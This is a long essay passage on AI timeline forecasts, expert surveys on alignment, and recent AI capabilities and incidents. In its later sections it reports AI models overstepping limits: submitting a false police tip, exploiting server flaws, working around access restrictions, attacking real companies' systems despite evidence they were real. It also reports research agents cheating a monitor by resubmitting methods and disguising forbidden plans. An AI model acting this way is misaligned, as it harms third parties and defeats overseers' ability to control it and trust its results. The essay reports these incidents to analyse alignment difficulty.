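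Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed more than 60 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all the surveys since. It pointed to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, though that match was partly luck, since Michie seems to have offered only five possible answers. Still, the survey shows that extreme optimism was never universal, and Muehlhauser thinks most of the optimists had learned from their mistakes by the mid-1970s. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was about useful programs for narrow jobs.

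### Why the old record looks so bad

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions by non-experts looked much the same, and so did 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

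Armstrong and Sotala later agreed that their comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than argument. Several people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside both groups and futurism. So the habit of saying "about twenty years" is real, but it is strongest among AGI researchers, who have the most reason to be optimistic.

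The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. As long as nobody has built AGI, a forecast of its date can be shown to be wrong only if it was too early. A 1970 forecast that AGI would take 200 years may be far too pessimistic, but nobody could have shown it to be wrong in 2012. A collection of failed forecasts would therefore consist of short ones even if researchers had no bias towards optimism.

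Armstrong and Sotala also argued, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts should be bad at forecasting when AGI will arrive. People become good judges by doing similar tasks repeatedly and soon finding out whether they were right, and researchers who forecast AGI can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, work whose length a manager can estimate, from insight, which nobody knows how to schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that a proof was probably not close, and the proof came 14 years later. This supports their point that such dates are unpredictable.

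### The dates move closer

The largest surveys of AI researchers show the opposite error. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. After six more years of progress, the 2022 forecast put the date at 2060. The forecast moved to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which took place after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared.

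A change of 13 years in little more than a year means that many researchers thought they had underestimated the pace of progress, but it is less clear what they had learned. The survey also included 32 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues had asked about the year before. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based their overall forecast on their forecasts for particular abilities, the two should have moved by more similar amounts.

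The wording of the question also had a large effect on the estimates. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, and their combined estimate was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their combined estimate was 34 years away. This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year change between surveys. But the change is probably real, because Grace and colleagues mixed the two wordings equally in both years, and even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

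Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied. The team checked for signs that those who didn't reply held different views and found nothing that would change the results much. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 still listed the results as coming soon. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey, while noting that prediction markets and models of computing power pointed to the 2030s.

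### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked another group in the 2023 survey when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. Questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also do every occupation better, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

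One explanation is that people answered a different question from the one they were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats 2116 as the date by which machines will have taken over the jobs, which could be decades after the machines are invented. But respondents were told to consider only whether full automation was feasible. Some may have ignored this, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy.

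Another explanation is that the questions brought different things to mind. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that machines would take over last. Imagining a robot surgeon may make automation seem harder than thinking about computer games does. People may also have taken "tasks" to mean small, well-defined pieces of work. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

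The late date also depends a lot on how they filled in the missing part of people's forecasts. Half of those asked about occupations gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and nothing beyond that. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and extended it. Suppose, as a simple case, that someone gives a 30% chance within 50 years and that the yearly chance stays constant. The curve reaches 50% after

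50 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.7) ≈ 97 years

If the same person had said 20% instead of 30%, the answer would be 155 years. Few people know their own beliefs precisely enough to choose between 20% and 30%, so a date in the next century may reflect little more than a feeling that the job will be hard.

Researchers expected machines to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 27 years, or around 2050. A smaller oddity is that this is three years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better than people. Both dates could be right if human mathematicians couldn't solve the problems either, but it seems more likely that nobody compared the answers. All this is good evidence that researchers have no settled model for working out a date. A summary of what experts believe that quotes 2047 should therefore quote 2116 as well.

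### Forecasts that somebody later scored

Forecasts of particular milestones are better evidence than forecasts of AGI, because events can show them to be too early or too late. The forecast for Millennium Prize problems was about 24 years too late, given the results of autumn 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from an earlier AI Impacts survey with what had happened by the time of the article. Researchers had expected machines to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but they did so in 2021. Researchers also made errors in the other direction. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and none had done so by the time of the article.

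The best-known forecasting error concerns MATH, a set of math contest problems. In 2021 the best model scored 6.9%, and forecasters commissioned by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected 52% by 2025, which he found surprisingly fast. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that a model scored 50.3% in 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked forecasters to predict the best score by the start of 2025, when it was 94.8%.

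One reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested a reason. When the forecasters made their predictions, all the published results came from models that had not been prompted to work through problems step by step. Adding such prompts was a simple change, but it broke the trend the forecasters were extending.

Skilled forecasters made this mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests, and the superforecasters were further off. Knowing about AI seems to have helped a little, which gives some support to the view that AGI researchers predict earlier dates partly because of their expertise.

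Forecasts for a single year have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
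| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for mathematics was almost exact, but the task was easier than the table suggests, because a new OpenAI model had already raised the score to 24% before some participants made their forecasts. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, expecting too little revenue and too much public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of its models helping someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters who expected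 human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys. In one early round, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. AI did so in 2026. This alone is weak evidence of poor judgement, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but at least one other forecast also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median forecast that AI would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030.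 A model matched that score soon after the survey closed, though only on the problems from one three-month period.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, gives the panel's latest forecasts for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that condition, the experts' forecasts imply an even chance by roughly 2057. The conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8) for an even chance overall, which is halfway between the experts' 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065.

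The dates are so late partly because the definition is strict. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and convince most of the panel. Still, another forecast in the same survey soon looked slow. It was for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The panel answered months before the mathematical results of the autumn.

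Forecasts of what language models would be able to do in several years have underestimated progress far more often than they have overestimated it, and this was true of forecasters with very different backgrounds. These errors are not independent, since one good model can prove several forecasts wrong at once, but they still make the old lesson that AI researchers expect too much too soon a poor guide to the present.

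### A wrong date and a wrong idea of what is missing

Yudkowsky's first claim is that researchers misunderstand what the problem requires, which is a bigger mistake than misjudging how long it will take. It is like a builder forgetting that houses need foundations, rather than finishing late because the roof took longer than expected. A record of inaccurate forecast dates therefore does not prove the claim, and a record of accurate ones would not refute it.

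Early AI researchers were wrong about both timing and the nature of intelligence. Simon expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1967, thirty years before one did. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of his contemporaries also believed that the principles behind all intelligent behaviour could be found in chess as easily as anywhere else. But the computer that eventually won had learned nothing useful for any other purpose. The researchers' idea of intelligence would have been just as wrong if a computer had won in 1967.

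In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues accepted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them. In hindsight, they needed vastly more computing power. They were partly right about the programs, because all the computers of 2026 would have been little use to someone who did not know how to train a network. The proposal even had a section on networks of artificial neurons. The researchers had identified most of the right problems but misjudged which would take longest to solve.

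More recent researchers may have done the same. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation machines would take over last, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, medicine and management. AI now does computing and mathematics better than most other things. Some respondents may have meant only that people would have to look after the machines until the end. But a researcher who thought mathematics would be the last work left to humans was wrong about what makes work hard for a machine, and shifting every forecast by ten years would not correct that error.

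Researchers also disagreed about what had driven past progress in AI. When asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved, they thought on average that halving the fall in computing prices would have slowed it most, and that halving research effort or improvements in algorithms would have slowed it least. Individual answers varied enormously, which suggests that researchers are also unlikely to agree on what AI still lacks.

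The jump from 2060 to 2047 supports the same conclusion. Someone with a list of the parts AGI still lacked could say which ones ChatGPT had supplied. The dates for particular tasks moved little, which suggests that most researchers had no such list and were simply impressed. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that researchers do not notice the gaps in their understanding. However, it counts against the conclusion most people would draw from that complaint, that AGI must be further away than researchers think.

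For the alignment problem, it matters a great deal whether AGI forecasts are too early or too late. People who expect AGI too soon waste money and lose credibility, while those who expect it too late may plan safety research for decades that they don't have.

### What AI researchers know about alignment

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. That view is reasonable for someone who expects AGI in the 2060s, but it is worrying if AGI arrives sooner than forecast.

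Agreeing with a short summary is easy, so Severin Field tried to find out how much experts knew. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field showed a list of terms to 111 experts, only about ten of whom were safety researchers. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals are. For instance, an AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

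Of the whole group, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, compared with 70% of academics. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The share who knew no more than the name was 33% for the alignment problem and 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

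Experts often don't know the vocabulary of a neighbouring subject. In the same survey, 43% knew at most the name of "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's experts did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Lenat had probably never heard anyone talk about alignment in the modern sense when he found H59 taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. He still understood the fault well enough to put some of his code out of the program's reach.

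More importantly, a researcher can define scalable oversight perfectly and have no idea how to supervise a system whose work nobody can check. Safety researchers know all these terms, and they still disagree about how hard alignment is. Field's survey is therefore evidence about who has read the alignment literature, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the problem.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity. Only 15% of survey respondents who knew scalable oversight well agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated.

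Field also ran a small experiment. The experts read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then answered the same questions again. Their views barely changed. If they were sceptical mainly because they did not know the arguments, the warnings might have had more effect. But a short passage teaches little, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

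The survey's biggest limitation is its sample. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The finding that most experts lack the basic vocabulary of alignment may therefore be true of university departments but false of the companies that build the most capable systems.

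### What insiders say

Senior researchers at those companies have said that alignment is unsolved. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team at OpenAI to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, one of the few dated targets anyone has set for alignment. OpenAI admitted in the announcement that nobody yet knew how to control such a system. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a person at alignment research and have it do much of the remaining work. Ten months later both men had left and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

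Leike moved to Anthropic, and in early 2026 he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, was less hopeful in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger thought existing models were mostly quite well aligned, but that developers had not yet faced the hardest part, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The two men know the same models and disagree mainly about how much good behaviour in present systems reveals about later ones, which no survey of researchers can settle.

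The argument became more public when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

Such an estimate doesn't measure how hard alignment is. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is too hard to solve in time, and a 50% chance that failure would lead to extinction. Another thinks the problem is fairly easy, but sees a 10% chance that some company will be too careless to use the solution, which would certainly lead to extinction. Both would put the risk of extinction at 10%, but they would recommend quite different remedies. The estimate does show that a person responsible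 for alignment at a leading company doesn't consider the matter settled. It also carries more weight than the same figure from a critic, because it is awkward for Hubinger's employer.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Anthropic's general answer to its critics, as its spokesperson told Nolan, is that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave these companies. His own plan for safer AI depends on a nonprofit outside them.

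Whether that is good advice depends on how much such people can change from the inside. Their departure removes a restraint on the company if managers listen to them, but staying does harm if managers mostly use their presence to reassure the public. Leike's experience at OpenAI is some evidence for the second possibility, though he responded by joining another leading company.

In 2008, Yudkowsky complained that people building AGI did not see what they lacked. Coxon and Robinson's complaint about their former employers is closer to the opposite. They say the companies know the problem is unsolved and carry on at a pace that makes sense only if it turns out to be easy. OpenAI's reply could be tested against its record, since a company that slows down when needed should be able to point to releases it delayed and to what it found during the delays.

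## What partly general AI systems have done so far

What AI systems have done is better evidence of danger than what insiders say about them. In 2008, no system was general enough to observe, so people could only reason from assumptions about whether partial solutions were dangerous. Today's systems have only some of the abilities of an AGI. Their record can show whether partial abilities already cause harm, and whether that harm comes from misuse, from the systems' own actions, or from an ability they lack, but it can't show what a much more capable system would do.

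### How uneven the systems are

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition of AGI from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for remembering associations such as a new colleague's name, three for the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall. People test a system by trying tasks of each kind on it and judging whether it can do them, rather than by giving it a fixed exam.

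| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored lowest on memory storage and second lowest on speed. It read, wrote and calculated quickly, but was slow or ineffective at quick tasks involving images, sounds or a mouse.

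*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that when the scores are added up, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. One could instead multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, but then GPT-5 would get zero, the same as GPT-4, which would hide a great deal of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total.

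Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have scored any model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the definition's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition was therefore little help in assessing the announcement in September by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus, who had helped write the definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

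A system's total score matters less for judging how dangerous it is than for deciding whether to call it AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus, one that can attack power grids and financial systems, and one that can do all AI research without people. None of these obviously needs a high score on all ten abilities.

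A zero for memory is also poor evidence that a system can't do long tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that developers make up for the missing memory by giving a model very long texts, and thought this would fail on tasks that take days or weeks. Developers have since found a partial way around this limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) started their AI research agents afresh for every attempt, but let each agent keep a file of what it had tried and how well each method had worked. The agents kept improving their results for up to 48 hours.

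### Breaking codes

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK, a signature scheme designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge its signatures, was a candidate for a new US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, had found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

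HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice until Mythos found one. The attack still takes exponentially longer as keys get bigger, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the security they had promised. For the smallest keys, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At a billion steps a second, this cuts the time from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to break.

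The work's supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on tracking ideas and choosing software. One of the AI agents rejected the crucial idea too early, but another pursued it and persuaded the first.

Mythos also made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. At first the model did not try, and responded that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. The model then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked.

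Neither result harmed anyone, because no product used HAWK and the full version of AES is still secure. Such results are useful because reviewers are supposed to break a weak candidate before people depend on it. Human cryptographers do this too, and they broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Even so, they moved up their own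 switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

Officials were less consistent about the danger. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA's own notice described the weaknesses as "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. Both assessments could be true, because if the weaknesses affect encryption, an enemy could record messages now and read them in a few years. That matters more for military secrets than for most people's email.

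Any harm would come from misuse, because a weakness in an algorithm does no harm until someone exploits it. The companies' secrecy gives defenders time, but probably not much. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but if two companies can make such discoveries within months of each other, a third probably can too. They acknowledged this possibility, writing that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

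In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who pointed out that the world was already replacing its older public-key algorithms. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. The December findings do not go that far, but they make the replacement much more urgent.

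### A flood of software flaws

Models have also become good at finding software flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another count puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding only 442 of the flaws, less than 0.5% of the total, so the other AI-assisted finds must come from many other researchers and companies.

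Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the recorded flaws. This share has stayed roughly steady, but 1.4% of 48,150 flaws is about 670, and 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the number recorded. This is consistent with Google's figures, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), which show that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

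Most of these flaws were already in the software when AI found them, and an attacker could have found them first. In July, attackers were using about 1% of the flaws that AI had found (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Finding a flaw helps anyone whose supplier repairs it quickly, but a public record of it may be bad for a small hospital running old software.

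The exploited share may also be the wrong number to watch, because VulnCheck's percentage doesn't change when someone breaks into ten times as many companies through a flaw that was already being exploited. In a September threat report on people who had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that mass-produced exploits are a smaller risk than AI speeding up every stage of an attack, which lets a criminal go after more victims with fewer resources.

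In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell security products and others sell the AI, but their forecast is specific enough to check during 2027.

### Agents that went too far

The worry with codes and software flaws is how people will use what a model finds. In other cases, the model itself did something nobody had asked for.

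On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the killer.

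The website treated the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model did this on its own, without anyone misusing it. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. An office temp given the same rules would know not to invent a murder witness. Anthropic can add a rule about forms, but it can't list everything a sensible person would know not to do, and this is much of what makes alignment hard.

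The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

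Persistence is also useful. Mythos gave up too easily on AES and found the attack only after a researcher pushed it to keep going. A developer wants a model that keeps trying when a problem is hard but stops when continuing would break a rule. Training that rewards finished tasks teaches persistence much more directly than it teaches a model when to stop.

More serious incidents came to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, which Fortune (2026) describes, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a real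 company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that any programmer could have downloaded.

People made the first mistake in all four cases, and a model that believes it is in an exercise has some excuse for attacking. But Opus 4.7 continued after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. Anthropic also edited one of Mythos 5's records to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. In the models' favour, Anthropic found that they never tried to hide what they did, stuck to the exercise, and in some cases tried to stop.

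The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Because this was a hacking exercise, the rate can't be applied to a model that is booking flights or summarising documents, but it is far too high for anyone who wants to test a model like Mythos 5 safely.

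No comparable figure exists for ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar break-ins and found only the four it already knew about, but most of those records probably came from models that could not reach the internet. Its earlier search of 141,000 records had missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January and which Anthropic discovered in August. Days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models had also hacked another company (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

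The delays may be more worrying than the damage. A company that takes months to notice a break-in by its own model could not stop a more capable model in time. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Developers are supposed to learn from working systems in this way, and in this case they did so after little harm.

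### Research skill without research judgement

AI companies now use models to improve models, and whether this is dangerous depends partly on how good those models are at safety research. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to reduce it. Each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

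The score for one test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.34, but if any share is zero, the score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

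The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

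The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to submit an idea but could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that the agents can try many reasonable ideas cheaply, which is very useful when there is a reliable way to test them.

Some agents tried to cheat, much as EURISKO's heuristic H59 had claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A monitor caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating the monitor could recognise.

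In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is encouraging for the plan to use each generation of models to align the next, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

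Models do much worse when there is nothing to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements first, and the test includes only pairs on which they had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general work, scored close to chance.

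The test has only 92 pairs. Someone who guessed on all of them would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and if 20 models guessed independently, the best of them would do so about half the time. So even Fable 5's result may be mostly luck. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals are better, since nobody carried out the research. But models have improved enormously at mathematics and programming over the same period, and there is no sign of a similar improvement on this test.

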